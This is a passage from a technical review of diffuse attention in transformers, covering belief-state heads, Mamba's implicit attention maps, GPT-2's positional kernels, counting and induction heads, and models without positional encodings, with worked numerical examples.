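Diffuse attention weights alone are compatible with almost any account of what a head does. Here, though, the decay rate can be calculated from x without fitting any parameter to the attention map. A general preference for recent tokens would also produce decaying weights, but it wouldn't explain why the decay factor is 0.55 at x = 0.15, or why a second head becomes necessary when x passes 1/3.

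However, Piotrowski and colleagues had noticed that the weights decayed at about this rate before they made the assumption from which they derived the full theory. The detailed predictions about values and embeddings are therefore more independent tests than the decay itself. The researchers also didn't change the attention weights to see whether the model's predictions depended on them; they only compared predicted and observed quantities.

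The match on Mess3 also leaves open what the head represents. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that Mess3's belief states and next-token probabilities can each be computed from the other by a linear map. A head that only added up evidence about the next token would therefore need the same decay rate and an equivalent triangle of values. The match is good evidence that the head adds up one contribution per token with the process's own decay rate, but weaker evidence that the model represents hidden states as such.

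It is also unclear how far the result extends. Mess3 can produce any sequence of tokens, while a language's grammar rules out most sequences. Mess3 also has only one decay rate. In a process with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.3, some parts of each token's correction would have to fade faster than others under the theory, and a single row of attention weights can't produce that. Piotrowski and colleagues note that the details of the correspondence no longer hold when the first layer has many heads. Their heads weight tokens by lag, so the theory doesn't cover heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current context.

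### Larger models and longer training

Deeper transformers can get much closer to the exact update, so the limits of one layer's additive update don't apply to transformers in general. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained a nine-layer model on five-state HMMs, with a new HMM for each sequence and its parameters encoded at the start. Over 20 tokens, the model's predictions diverged from the exact Bayesian ones by an average of 0.00011 nats. The paper also reports a total variation distance of 0.018, which is slightly too large to be consistent with that divergence, but either error is small.

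But longer training doesn't necessarily lead to exact beliefs. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 for 100 million steps and regularly measured how well a linear probe could recover the exact belief from its activations. The error fell for tens of millions of steps, then rose and began to level off. This is consistent with the model settling on a nearby approximation it can express, but the evidence comes from a single run, and a simple model of the process didn't fit the measurements quantitatively.

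Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on HMMs. They gave each model 20,000 letters generated by an HMM and fitted linear probes to its residual stream. Across 40 HMMs, the probe on the best layer explained 83 to 99 percent of the variance in the belief state. When they then altered the activations at the last ten positions to encode a different belief, the model's predictions moved towards that belief. Inserting a random belief instead did not move the predictions towards the same target.

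Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* that language models process HMMs with something closer to a predictor based on the last few tokens, rather than exact iterative Bayesian inference. In Qwen3-1.7B, they found early layers where a probe could read the exact belief but replacing the activations didn't change the predictions in the expected way. They also trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on a three-state HMM. It attended mostly to recent tokens, and its output weights were almost identical to those of a linear predictor that used the last eight.

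The two accounts are hard to tell apart when old evidence fades quickly. With a decay factor of 0.55, the last eight tokens have 99 percent of the total weight, so an exponentially decaying attention row looks much like a short window. With a factor of 0.95, the last eight tokens have only about a third of the weight in a long context. The best test would be a slow process, where ignoring older tokens makes predictions worse. The HMMs used by Balcells and colleagues were mostly slow, yet Qwen3.5-9B's most accurate predictions on their four main examples were only about as good as those of an ideal predictor limited to the last 11 tokens. Balcells and colleagues also found more information in the model's activations than its output used.

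None of these language-model experiments tests whether attention weights decay at the rate given by an eigenvalue. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) tests a related prediction about depth. It disturbed a transformer's input along different eigenvectors of a Markov chain and measured how many layers the effects lasted. The slowest effect to fade, for an eigenvalue of 0.862, persisted for 6.84 layers, while the fastest that could be measured reliably faded within 1.27 layers.

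Two other papers extend the belief-state theory to processes with several parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts the activation geometry for processes made of separate components. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies interacting agents and reports that transformers represent the belief about each one separately, so that replacing one belief steers the model's predictions.

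Evidence of this kind needs an untrained model as a control. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) grouped a trained transformer's activations into states and measured the transitions between them. In the easy cases, an untrained transformer of the same design showed nearly the same transitions. Some structure in the activations evidently comes from the input sequence, whether or not the model has learned to use it.

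### A recurrence that gives the same row

The decaying weights can also come from a model with no attention at all. Suppose a model keeps one number h, multiplies it by a at each step, and adds the new input:

h(t) = a h(t−1) + x(t)

Here x(t) is the input at step t. Substituting the formula into itself gives

h(t) = x(t) + a x(t−1) + a² x(t−2) + a³ x(t−3) + …

With a = 0.55, the coefficients are 1, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17, the same as for the Mess3 head. If each input is the correction for the current token, h is the constrained belief minus π. A recurrent model can therefore compute the constrained belief without storing any past tokens, while the attention head attends to every token again at each step.

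Many recurrent models use a more general version of this formula. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) gives the common form as h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t), with output y(t) = C(t) h(t), where h is now a vector. The past affects the output only through h. In Mamba, a well-known example, A, B and C depend on the input, so the model can keep its state at some tokens and mostly erase it at others.

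Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, expanded this formula to write Mamba as an attention map. The weight that position i gives to position j is

C(i) × [A(i) × A(i−1) × … × A(j+1)] × B(j)

The product in brackets is the fraction of the old state that survives from token j to token i. Suppose B and C are always 1, and the decay factors at tokens 2, 3 and 4 are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. At token 4, the weights on tokens 1 to 4 are 0.081, 0.09, 0.9 and 1. The decay factor at token 3 nearly erased the old state, multiplying the weights on tokens 1 and 2 by 0.1.

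In one coordinate of a recurrent state, the ratio between the weights on tokens 1 and 2 stays the same at every later position, because every later decay factor applies to both. A full Mamba channel is less restricted because it adds up several coordinates with different decay rates. A softmax head doesn't have this restriction and can skip token 3 while giving token 1 a large weight. The Mess3 head still keeps the ratios between its weights on earlier tokens fixed, though softmax attention doesn't require it.

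*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) extended the method to other recurrent models, including Griffin and RWKV. It also added parts of Mamba that the earlier maps had left out, such as its gate and a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence. A map of the recurrence alone can miss information that the convolution has already moved between tokens.

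### Reading a recurrent model's map

These maps reproduce the output of the part of the layer they cover, so they can show how far back that part can draw on its inputs. If almost none of an old state survives, the value written there can contribute almost nothing through that state. The maps also let researchers apply methods such as attention rollout to recurrent models.

Mamba's weights, however, don't have to sum to 1 and can be negative, so attention entropy doesn't apply to them directly. *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (2024) describes Mamba's core as a form of linear attention with a forget gate and no normalisation. Rescaling the weights for display can also make attention look diffuse where there is hardly any. Ali and colleagues stretched their maps to a common range and warn that some columns that look diffuse have little activity.

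A map may also depend on how we write the formula. Suppose a layer's output is the product of two inputs, x(1) x(2). We can write this as a weight of x(2) on the first input and zero on the second, or as zero on the first and a weight of x(1) on the second. Both maps give the right output, but they credit different tokens. Gates also multiply quantities, so the method of Wolf and colleagues has to put one factor in the map and treat the other as the input.

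Ali and colleagues tested their maps by blacking out image patches in order of mapped relevance and measuring how accurately the model still classified the image, averaged over the amount removed. When they removed the most relevant patches first, average accuracy was 17.3 percent for Mamba and 20.7 percent for a transformer with its own attention maps. When they removed the least relevant first, it was 34.0 and 40.8 percent. A good map should give low accuracy in the first test and high accuracy in the second, so Mamba's map did better in the first and worse in the second. They suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about which map is more faithful.

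## What do heads with diffuse attention collect from a sequence of tokens?

The Mess3 heads weight tokens by lag, and the weights fall off gradually, so attention spreads over many tokens. Language models also have heads like this, which collect a summary of recent text. Other heads in language models spread their attention because many earlier positions have contexts similar to the current one, and these heads collect what came next in those contexts. A row of attention weights can look equally diffuse for both kinds of head.

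### Separating distance from content

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so in the first layer every key has one part from the token and one from the position. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, uses this to split the attention of GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version. The score is a sum of two parts, and the softmax's exponential turns the sum into a product:

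weight(i) = pos(i) content(i) / [pos(1) content(1) + … + pos(n) content(n)]

The factor content(i) depends on the token at position i, while pos(i) depends on the position but not on the token there. Gibson rescales the pos(i) values to sum to 1 and calls them the positional kernel, which is the attention row the head would produce if every token were the same. Both factors also depend on the current token through the query, but Gibson found that this changes the kernel only a little.

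Suppose the kernel over three positions is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the middle token has a content factor of 4 while the others have 1. The products are 0.2, 1.2 and 0.5, which normalise to weights of 0.11, 0.63 and 0.26. The middle token gets the most weight because of its content, even though the kernel is largest at the latest position.

The split isn't exact, because layer normalization divides the combined vector by its length, which depends on both parts. Gibson's approximation of that length works fairly well because GPT-2's token and position vectors are nearly perpendicular. About 5 percent of the attention weight in the approximate rows typically falls on different positions than in the true rows.

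The first layer has three types of kernel. Local kernels cover the last few tokens, slowly decaying kernels cover roughly the last 50, and uniform kernels treat all positions about equally. A head with a nearly uniform kernel can still have peaked attention rows. One such head in the first layer attends almost entirely to earlier copies of the current token, so its rows are peaked whenever there is only one earlier copy.

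A cruder way to separate the two parts is to run the model without one of them. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* does this with a two-layer attention-only model. With position vectors alone, one head put 0.59 of its weight two tokens back, 0.28 one token back and 0.10 three tokens back. When the tokens were included too, its attention flattened into something like a weighted average of the last five tokens. These attention patterns are averaged over random sequences, so some of the flattening may come from the averaging.

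### Six heads that summarise recent text

Six of the twelve first-layer heads in GPT-2 small have kernels that decay slowly and weights that depend only weakly on content. Gibson shows that their combined output is close to a simple sum over recent tokens.

The obstacle to such a sum is the denominator in the formula above, which depends on every token in the context. But the denominator is an average of the content factors, weighted by the kernel, and an average over many tokens doesn't fluctuate much. If the tokens were independent, its variance would be the variance of one content factor multiplied by the sum of the squared kernel weights. That sum is 1/m for a kernel spread evenly over m tokens, so with 50 tokens the denominator's standard deviation would be about a seventh of a single factor's.

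Gibson therefore treats the denominators as constants, which he measures on one sample text, and replaces the six similar kernels with a single shared one. With the current token held fixed, the heads' combined output is then approximately

pos(1) f(token 1) + … + pos(n) f(token n)

where f assigns a fixed vector to each token in the vocabulary. This sum has the same form as the output of the Mess3 heads. It resembles a bag of words, an old way of representing a text by its word counts without their order, except that recent tokens count for more.

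To find out what the model does with this summary, Gibson calculated how much each token in the vocabulary would push each first-layer MLP neuron up or down. In neuron 704, the strongest upward pushes come from tokens such as "favour", "centre", "London" and "BBC", and the strongest downward pushes from "favor", "center", "Texas" and "baseball". This neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English by adding up many small pieces of evidence. Using the model's weights and the one sample text, Gibson also found neurons for astronomy, religious texts and computer code. Neuron 704 wasn't active on that text, so its apparent role can't be an artefact of the sample.

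On 1,000 web texts, the predicted and actual inputs from the six heads to these neurons had a median correlation of 0.95, with 14 percent of the variance unexplained. The approximation was worse for texts with an unusual share of stop words (very common words such as "the"), because three of the heads weight these words differently from others. For the religion neuron, the approximation consistently underestimated the heads' input on the Bible. Gibson put "the" at the current position in every measurement, so the accuracy for other current tokens is less certain.

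These heads are about as close as a language model gets to the textbook picture of diffuse attention as pooling. No single position matters much, and token order is mostly lost. But their attention maps don't show that the pooled vectors can separate British spelling from American.

### Do the weights follow the token or the position?

Gibson's method is hard to apply to models with RoPE, where the effect of position can differ from token to token. A head could in principle attend more to one word than another at even positions and less at odd ones, so it would have no single positional kernel.

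Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, use a test that works with any encoding. They swap earlier tokens and check whether the scores move with them. The head is behaving symbolically on that input if the scores move with the tokens, and positionally if they stay where they were.

They also prove that a head can be both positional and symbolic only if its attention to the earlier tokens is uniform. If we swap the tokens at positions 3 and 7, a positional head keeps position 7's score the same, while a symbolic head gives position 7 the score position 3 had. For a head that is both, the two scores must therefore have been equal, and the same argument applies to every other pair. Similarly, a head that is nearly positional and nearly symbolic must have nearly equal scores.

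The test is therefore least informative for the flattest rows. If a row is exactly uniform, that input can't show whether the head's scores are independent of content or depend on content and happen to be equal for these tokens. Telling the two apart requires an input on which the row isn't flat.

Urrutia and colleagues scored every head in Gemma-2 2B on a prompt that listed 256 people with their favourite colours and then asked about one of them. Heads in early layers behaved mostly positionally and those in later layers more symbolically. Whether a head counted as positional also depended partly on the input. Symbolic behaviour predominated when the question was about the first person in the list, and positional behaviour gradually replaced it as the question moved to people nearer the end.

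### Counting characters with an average

Some heads use both content and distance. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to estimate the number of characters since the last line break, and heads in the first layer compute much of this estimate with diffuse attention.

Counting heads use the previous line break as a reference point, because averaging equal values gives the same result for ten tokens as for twenty. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends only to that line break. It then gradually shifts its attention to the tokens in the line, spreading it over a limited number of them. The share of attention left on the line break therefore indicates how far along the line the model is.

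Suppose a head attends only to the line break for the first 5 tokens after it and can then spread its attention over as many as 10 tokens. Tokens average about 4 characters. In a simplified version of what Gurnee and colleagues describe, the head estimates 20 characters when all its weight is on the line break, 40 when half is, and 60 when none is. The estimate also rises if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and falls if they are shorter.

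Different heads switch at different distances, so together they cover the whole line. The combined output of five first-layer heads predicted the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues call the line break an attention sink, but here its weight carries information. Removing a sink from the attention map and rescaling the other weights is sensible when the sink's value is near zero. Here, that would make the diffuse part look like a plain average of recent tokens, and the count would be lost.

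### Finding earlier contexts that match

An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the current token is "Harry", the head attends to "Potter" and makes it more likely as the next token. This requires two layers. A head in an earlier layer copies each token into the next position, so that the position of "Potter" also contains "Harry". The induction head attends to positions where the copied token matches the current one.

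Most theory about induction heads assumes that they attend only to exact matches, so their attention is concentrated on a single match or divided evenly among several. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) works out what happens when the attention is softer. It studies sequences in which the next token depends on the previous k tokens, with probabilities that change from sequence to sequence, so the model must estimate them from the sequence itself.

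The circuit has k heads in the first layer. One copies the token one step back, another the token two steps back, and so on, so that every position holds its own token and the k tokens before it. The second layer has a single head. For each past position s, it compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before s, and adds β to the score for each place where they agree. Its value is the token at s, which followed those k earlier tokens.

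Let overlap(s) be the number of places that agree, from 0 to k. The softmax then gives the predicted probability of token m:

P(m) = [sum of exp(β overlap(s)) over positions s that hold m] / [sum of exp(β overlap(s)) over all positions s]

Each past position adds weight to the token it holds, in proportion to the exponential of how well its context matches the current one. In the general version, each lag can have its own β.

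Attention weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. This constraint was an obstacle for the springs, but this task requires it, because the numbers in the prediction must also be non-negative and sum to 1.

### An example with two tokens of context

Take k = 2 and suppose there are 52 past positions to compare. In 2 of them, both context tokens match, and A came next both times. In 10, one of the two tokens matches, and A came next 3 times. In the other 40, neither matches, and A came next 10 times.

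With β = 4, the attention weights are proportional to exp(8) ≈ 2,981 for each exact match, exp(4) ≈ 54.6 for each half match, and 1 for each non-match. With β = 1, these values are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.

| Past context | Positions | Followed by A | Share of attention, β = 4 | Share of attention, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tokens match | 2 | 2 | 0.911 | 0.180 |
| One token matches | 10 | 3 | 0.083 | 0.332 |
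| Neither matches | 40 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.488 |
| Probability of A | | | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The heads with β = 4 and β = 1 compare contexts in the same way and copy the same values, and they differ only in β. The effective number of positions is 3.2 for the first and 41 for the second, so judging by the attention map alone, the first seems to retrieve and the second to pool almost every position available to it.

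### Why a softer match can predict better

Counting only exact matches would give A a probability of 1 from just two observations. Every other token would get a probability of 0, which is a serious error if one of them comes next. N-gram models, which predicted words from counts of short phrases before neural networks became the standard language models, had the same problem. Long contexts are informative but rarely repeat, so their counts are unreliable.

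The traditional remedy is smoothing. One method, Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, mixes the estimate from the full context with estimates from shorter contexts and from overall frequencies. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that soft matching does something similar. In the example, A follows in 29 percent of all positions, 50 percent of single-token matches and 100 percent of exact matches. An exact match counts as two single-token matches, one for each token. With β = 1, the head's prediction is a mixture of these three percentages with weights of 0.63, 0.29 and 0.07. With β = 4, the weights are 0.01, 0.11 and 0.88.

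Traditional Jelinek–Mercer smoothing uses fixed mixing weights, but the head's weights depend on how many matches of each kind the sequence contains. If the full context has never occurred before, its term is zero and only the partial matches contribute. Unlike an ordinary n-gram model, the head also counts matches that agree on an older token but not the latest one.

D'Angelo and colleagues also derive an approximate rule for how large β should be. With five possible tokens and the paper's standard settings, the rule gives about 1.6 for a sequence of 32 tokens, 2.0 for 64 and 4.4 for 1,024. The ideal attention gets sharper as the context grows because exact matches become common enough to trust, whereas softmax tends to flatten attention in long contexts. In a short sequence, diffuse attention can be correct because there is little data.

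### Pseudo-counts from the start token

Another traditional remedy is to pretend to have seen every possible token a few extra times. With five possible tokens and one added pseudo-count for each, the two exact matches give A a probability of 3/7, or 0.43, and each of the other tokens 1/7.

A start token lets the head do this without any partial matches. In the circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues, the start token's vector is an equal mixture of all possible tokens, and its score doesn't depend on the sequence. Attention to it therefore adds the same constant to every token's count. With very large β and α pseudo-counts for each of V tokens, the prediction becomes

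P(m) = [N(m) + α] / [N + αV]

where N is the number of exact matches and N(m) is how many of them token m followed.

The start token's share of attention is αV / (N + αV). This is 5/7, or 71 percent, in the example, but it would fall to 20 percent with 20 exact matches and 5 percent with 95. A large weight on the start token therefore means the head has little evidence. Dropping the start token as an uninformative sink and rescaling the remaining weights would raise the estimated probability from 0.43 to 1.

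It is unclear whether this happens in language models. D'Angelo and colleagues fixed the start token's vector as an equal mixture in their trained models, so those models didn't have to learn it. In the Gemma 7B head that detects apostrophes, the start token's value vector is so short that it would add hardly any pseudo-counts.

### What the trained models did

D'Angelo and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on two kinds of task, using sequences with five possible tokens and a context of two, and measured how far the models' predictions were from the true probabilities. Some models had a simplified architecture, and others were standard transformers with MLPs and layer normalization.

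In the first task, each context's probabilities were independent of every other context's. The best possible predictor adds a constant pseudo-count to the counts from exact matches. Without a start token, a hand-built circuit with β = 100 was no better than raw counting, which does badly on short sequences. A circuit with β set by the rule came close to the best predictor, and so did the trained models, which spread their attention over partial matches. With a start token, the trained models also came close to the best predictor, but they attended to exact matches and the start token instead.

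The partial matches in this task contain no information about what follows the current context. The models without a start token attended to them anyway because doing so diluted a few unreliable exact matches. When the models had a start token, they used it for this instead, and the partial matches lost most of their attention.

In the second task, contexts that ended in the same token had related probabilities, so partial matches did contain useful evidence. The trained models spread their attention over these matches even when a start token was available. They also gave more weight to a match on the latest token than to one on the older token, which makes sense because only the latest token linked the contexts. All the models predicted substantially better than smoothing with any fixed pseudo-count, but this comparison isn't very demanding because those baselines can't use partial matches.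 It is more impressive that a hand-built circuit with just two trainable numbers, one β for each lag, did as well as the fully trained transformers.

A model that attends to partial matches may be using them as evidence or only as padding, and the attention map looks much the same either way. Adding a start token distinguished the two cases. The evidence that the trained models use the predicted circuit comes from their attention patterns, weights and accuracy. D'Angelo and colleagues leave larger models and natural text to future work.

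Induction heads in real language models also match more loosely than this. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often match literal tokens, while those in middle layers match more abstract properties. Some match words across languages, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Counting token overlaps would miss these matches, so such a head's attention could look diffuse and unrelated to the text even when it is quite selective.

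### One head with three behaviours

So far, each head has had one job. Luger and colleagues looked across a broad range of text at one of the heads that Haiku uses to measure line width, and found that it does at least three things:

- From a line break, it attends to the previous line break. This is the behaviour that Gurnee and colleagues had studied.
- From the second part of a year, it attends to the first. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
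- From a later part of a long word, it attends to an earlier part, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

Luger and colleagues also projected the head's queries, keys and outputs onto the few directions in which they vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three projections, which suggests the distinction is present in the head and not only in a human reader's interpretation. The researchers treat such projections as a source of hypotheses, not proof, because attention may depend on directions the projections leave out.

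Averaging a head like this over a dataset blends its separate behaviours and makes it look diffuse. Suppose it is active in 100 rows. In 40 of them, it joins the parts of a word or year and puts all its weight one token back. In the other 60, it attends from one line break to the previous one, which is 11 to 20 tokens back, with each distance equally common. Averaged by lag, the map has a weight of 0.4 at lag 1 and 0.06 at each lag from 11 to 20. Its effective number of positions is 7.8, compared with 1 for each individual row.

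No row behaves like the average, which looks like a single head that attends to the previous token and also keeps a faint summary of older text. The average also combines words and years, because both are at lag 1, and spreads the line breaks over ten lags. Sorting the rows by the type of current token before averaging would separate all three, but that requires knowing which types to look for. The clusters in the projections can help identify them.

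A narrower dataset creates a different problem, because it can hide some of the head's behaviours. In line-wrapped prose chosen to study line breaks, the newline behaviour would stand out, but years might hardly appear. Even a correct description of a behaviour can be incomplete. The tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 the same way, but when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention maps nor the features behind the scores had shown this limit.

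A head with one behaviour can also appear to have many. Luger and colleagues studied another head in Haiku that earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions. Across a broader range of text, it also attended to relevant content in classification tasks and dialogues. This time, the projections formed one continuous cloud. Their best guess is that the head has a single general function, finding content that the model is about to repeat, but they aren't fully convinced.

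### One behaviour across several heads

A behaviour can also be spread across several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into many simple parts, which they trained so that any given input would need only a few. In the attention layers, these parts typically spanned several heads. Attention to the previous token was one of the behaviours they found distributed this way.

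Sometimes the attention map of one head shows only part of a behaviour. The effect of GPT-2's six slowly decaying heads on a neuron makes sense only when their outputs are added together, and each of Haiku's counting heads is precise over only part of the line. But a person can still understand each counting head separately, and the same is probably true of the heads in previous-token attention. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are visible only when several heads are viewed together, though they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

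## How does diffuse attention change without positional encodings?

GPT-2's summary heads give more weight to recent tokens because the model adds a position vector to every token. A model without positional encodings (NoPE) doesn't, so its heads can weight a token only by the contents of its vector. In a one-layer model, the final output therefore contains no information about the order of the earlier tokens. In a deeper model, the causal mask makes that information available again, and a head can recover it while giving equal weight to every token it can attend to.

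### One layer can't see order

Suppose a one-layer NoPE model reads "dog bites man" followed by a full stop, and the head's scores from the full stop are 2 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other words. Leaving out the full stop's own share, the attention weights are about 0.79 for "dog" and 0.11 for each of the others. If the text is "man bites dog", each word keeps the same score and value, because its key and value come from the word alone. "Dog" still gets a weight of 0.79, although it is now third instead of first. The weighted average is the same sum with its terms in a different order, so the model must make the same prediction after both sentences.

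The attention row in this example isn't uniform. Without positional encoding (NoPE), distance can't affect the scores directly, but content can still produce any pattern. *RePo* (2025) makes a similar point by writing NoPE as rotary encoding with every token at the same position.

Urrutia and colleagues call an attention head symbolic when each token's score moves with it as the tokens are reordered, and a head without positional encodings (NoPE) behaves this way on every input. They prove that one layer with a single symbolic head can't return the token at a given position in a list, but it can find the entry with a given label.

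A NoPE head's weights are uniform only if all the scores are equal. The scores may be equal because the tokens are alike, as neighbouring readings of the Van der Pol oscillator nearly are, or because the head has learned to ignore their differences.

### Average maps in recommender models

In an early example, *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, Kang and McAuley (2018) used a small transformer to predict which product, game or film a user will choose next. Without position vectors, the model's attention weights were nearly uniform when averaged at each position.

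Because the map is an average, the individual rows may still have been peaked. This would happen if, for example, the head always attended to the item most similar to the latest one and that item could be anywhere in the history.

The average can also keep its shape without position embeddings. *Prospective Preference Enhanced Mixed Attentive Model for Session-based Recommendation* (2022) compares attention maps with and without these embeddings on two datasets, YC and LF. On YC, removing the embeddings changed the weights from favouring the last item to being about equal at all positions. On LF, the weights in sessions of more than four items had a similar shape with or without them, probably because people choose different items early and late in those sessions, so the items themselves indicate their positions.

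Removing the position vectors changed the accuracy of Kang and McAuley's recommender only slightly. A ranking score (higher is better) rose from 0.314 to 0.318 on beauty products, where the average user had only 7.6 recorded actions. It fell on the other three datasets, by as much as 0.027. Kang and McAuley's claim that order doesn't matter to the model without position vectors would be true of one attention layer, but their standard model has two.

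### How the causal mask restores order

Under a causal mask, each position averages over a different set of tokens. Take two layers, each with a head that attends evenly to every visible token, and ignore the residual stream. If the inputs are 3, 0 and 0, the first layer outputs the running averages 3, 1.5 and 1, and the second layer averages these to give 1.83 at the last position. If the inputs are 0, 3 and 0, the running averages are 0, 1.5 and 1, and the second layer gives 0.83. The first layer's output at the last position is 1 in both cases, but its output at the first position differs, which changes the second layer's average.

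Two flat attention maps therefore weight the tokens unevenly in the final output. The first token gets 61 percent of the weight, the second 28 percent and the third 11 percent, because earlier tokens enter more of the running averages.

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that a single uniform head can recover the exact position. In their construction, every token has the same key, so the head at position i gives each of the i visible tokens a weight of 1/i. The value is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. The head's output is then

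(1/i) × 1 + (1/i) × 0 + … + (1/i) × 0 = 1/i

and the MLP can convert 1/i into i.

Later layers can use i to build a relative encoding. Suppose the query at position i contains the components (1, −i) and the key at position j contains (j, 1). These components add j − i, the negative of the lag, to the dot product, so a token 10 steps back loses 10 from its score. ALiBi applies the same kind of distance penalty.

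This counting head collects no information about the text, although its attention map looks like pure pooling. Every value except the start token's is zero, so the output reflects only how far that token's share of attention has shrunk. The counting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku use the previous line break in a similar way.

In long contexts, the shrinking share becomes hard to measure. The difference between 1/10 and 1/11 is 0.009, but between 1/1000 and 1/1001 it is 0.000001. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the last two fractions round to the same value. The proof shows what a NoPE model could compute with exact arithmetic, but it doesn't show that trained models count like this.

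A model may be able to recover position without a start token. The average of i independent values has 1/i of the variance of a single value, so the typical size of a head's output also depends on the token's position. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work that found this kind of positional information in the variance of transformers' hidden states.

### Language models trained without encodings

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, such as copying, addition and sorting. On most tasks, they trained on problems of length up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. NoPE handled the longer problems at least as well as the best explicit method, the relative encoding from an earlier language model, T5. This encoding adds a learned number to the attention score for each range of lags.

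They then compared the models' attention maps. For each layer, they measured the divergence between every head in one model and every head in the other, and kept the smallest value. NoPE's maps were closest to those of the model with T5's encoding and furthest from those of the models with rotary or absolute encoding.

This is weak evidence about how NoPE represents position, because the comparison keeps only the smallest divergence between heads. If each model had one exactly uniform head in a layer, the two layers would count as identical, however different their other heads were.

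In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a larger, 1.1-billion-parameter NoPE model on about 100 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. At that length, its perplexity on books was 14.6, against 14.5 for a comparable model with RoPE. The NoPE model's perplexity stayed close to this level up to about 2,400 tokens, then rose steeply, reaching 327 at 4,096. Its average attention entropy began to rise sharply at the same length as its perplexity.

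Softmax dispersion increases gradually as the context grows, so it doesn't easily explain such an abrupt change by itself. Something else probably changed just beyond the training length, perhaps the position signal that the model learned to extract from the mask.

Whatever its origin, the diffuse attention seems to have caused much of the damage. When Wang and colleagues multiplied every attention score by 1.2 and changed nothing else, perplexity at 4,096 tokens fell from 327 to 16.0. No such multiplier made the RoPE model work on longer inputs. Its problem at new lengths is more likely to be rotation angles that were absent from training.

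Sharpening all the heads equally worked less well at greater lengths. A factor of 1.8 still left perplexity at 199 for 16,384 tokens and raised perplexity at the original 2,048 tokens to 30.4. One reason is that the heads' entropies vary widely, settling at values from about 1 to about 10. If these are in bits, which is likely given how high they are, the effective number of positions a head attends to ranges from about 2 to about 1,000.

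Wang and colleagues therefore tuned a separate factor for each of the 704 heads, which reduced perplexity at 16,384 tokens to 30.4. Within each layer, the heads with the most concentrated attention tended to get the largest factors. Most of the harm from a rise in average entropy can come from the few heads whose attention has to stay concentrated.

### Why NoPE models start out diffuse

A NoPE head can learn to attend to the previous token, but this may take longer. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues trained models of about half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens. The NoPE model had a higher loss than the RoPE model throughout training.

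They trace the difference to the first steps of training. Random initial embeddings are small, so all the tokens start close together. Similar tokens get similar scores, which makes each weight in row i of the attention matrix close to 1/i. Averaging similar vectors evenly can't spread them further apart, so the next layer also receives similar vectors and attends almost evenly.

They define the positional bias of an attention map using a number c for every pair of positions, with the numbers in each row summing to zero. The bias is the average, over rows, of the sum of each attention weight times its c. A uniform row contributes zero for any choice of c. A previous-token head has a large bias if c is positive at lag 1 and negative elsewhere. The gradient of this bias shows how quickly training could introduce such a pattern.

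Gelberg and colleagues prove that if the initial embeddings differ from their running averages by at most a small amount ε, the bias in every layer is at most a constant times ε. The bias's gradients with respect to the query and key matrices are also at most a constant times ε. The constants depend on the number of layers and heads but not on the sequence length.

The constants could be large, because layer normalization can magnify small differences between embeddings before a head compares them, so direct measurements are more convincing. At initialization, the gradients towards attending to the current token and to the previous token were both smaller in NoPE models than in RoPE models, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

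This analysis covers only the beginning of training, so it doesn't imply a permanent disadvantage. The NoPE model of Wang and colleagues, trained on about six times as many tokens, almost matched its RoPE counterpart. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but it would explain both results if NoPE models learn slowly at first and catch up with longer training. If so, diffuse attention in a lightly trained NoPE model may be left over from initialization and may have no function.

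### Prompts that repeat one token

A prompt made of one repeated token is the extreme case of similar tokens. In a NoPE model, all the scores in a row are then equal, so the attention weights in that row are uniform. Averaging identical values gives the same vector at every position, and this repeats in each layer. Gelberg and colleagues point out that such a model gives the same output at every position, and that the prompt provides no training signal for its query and key matrices.

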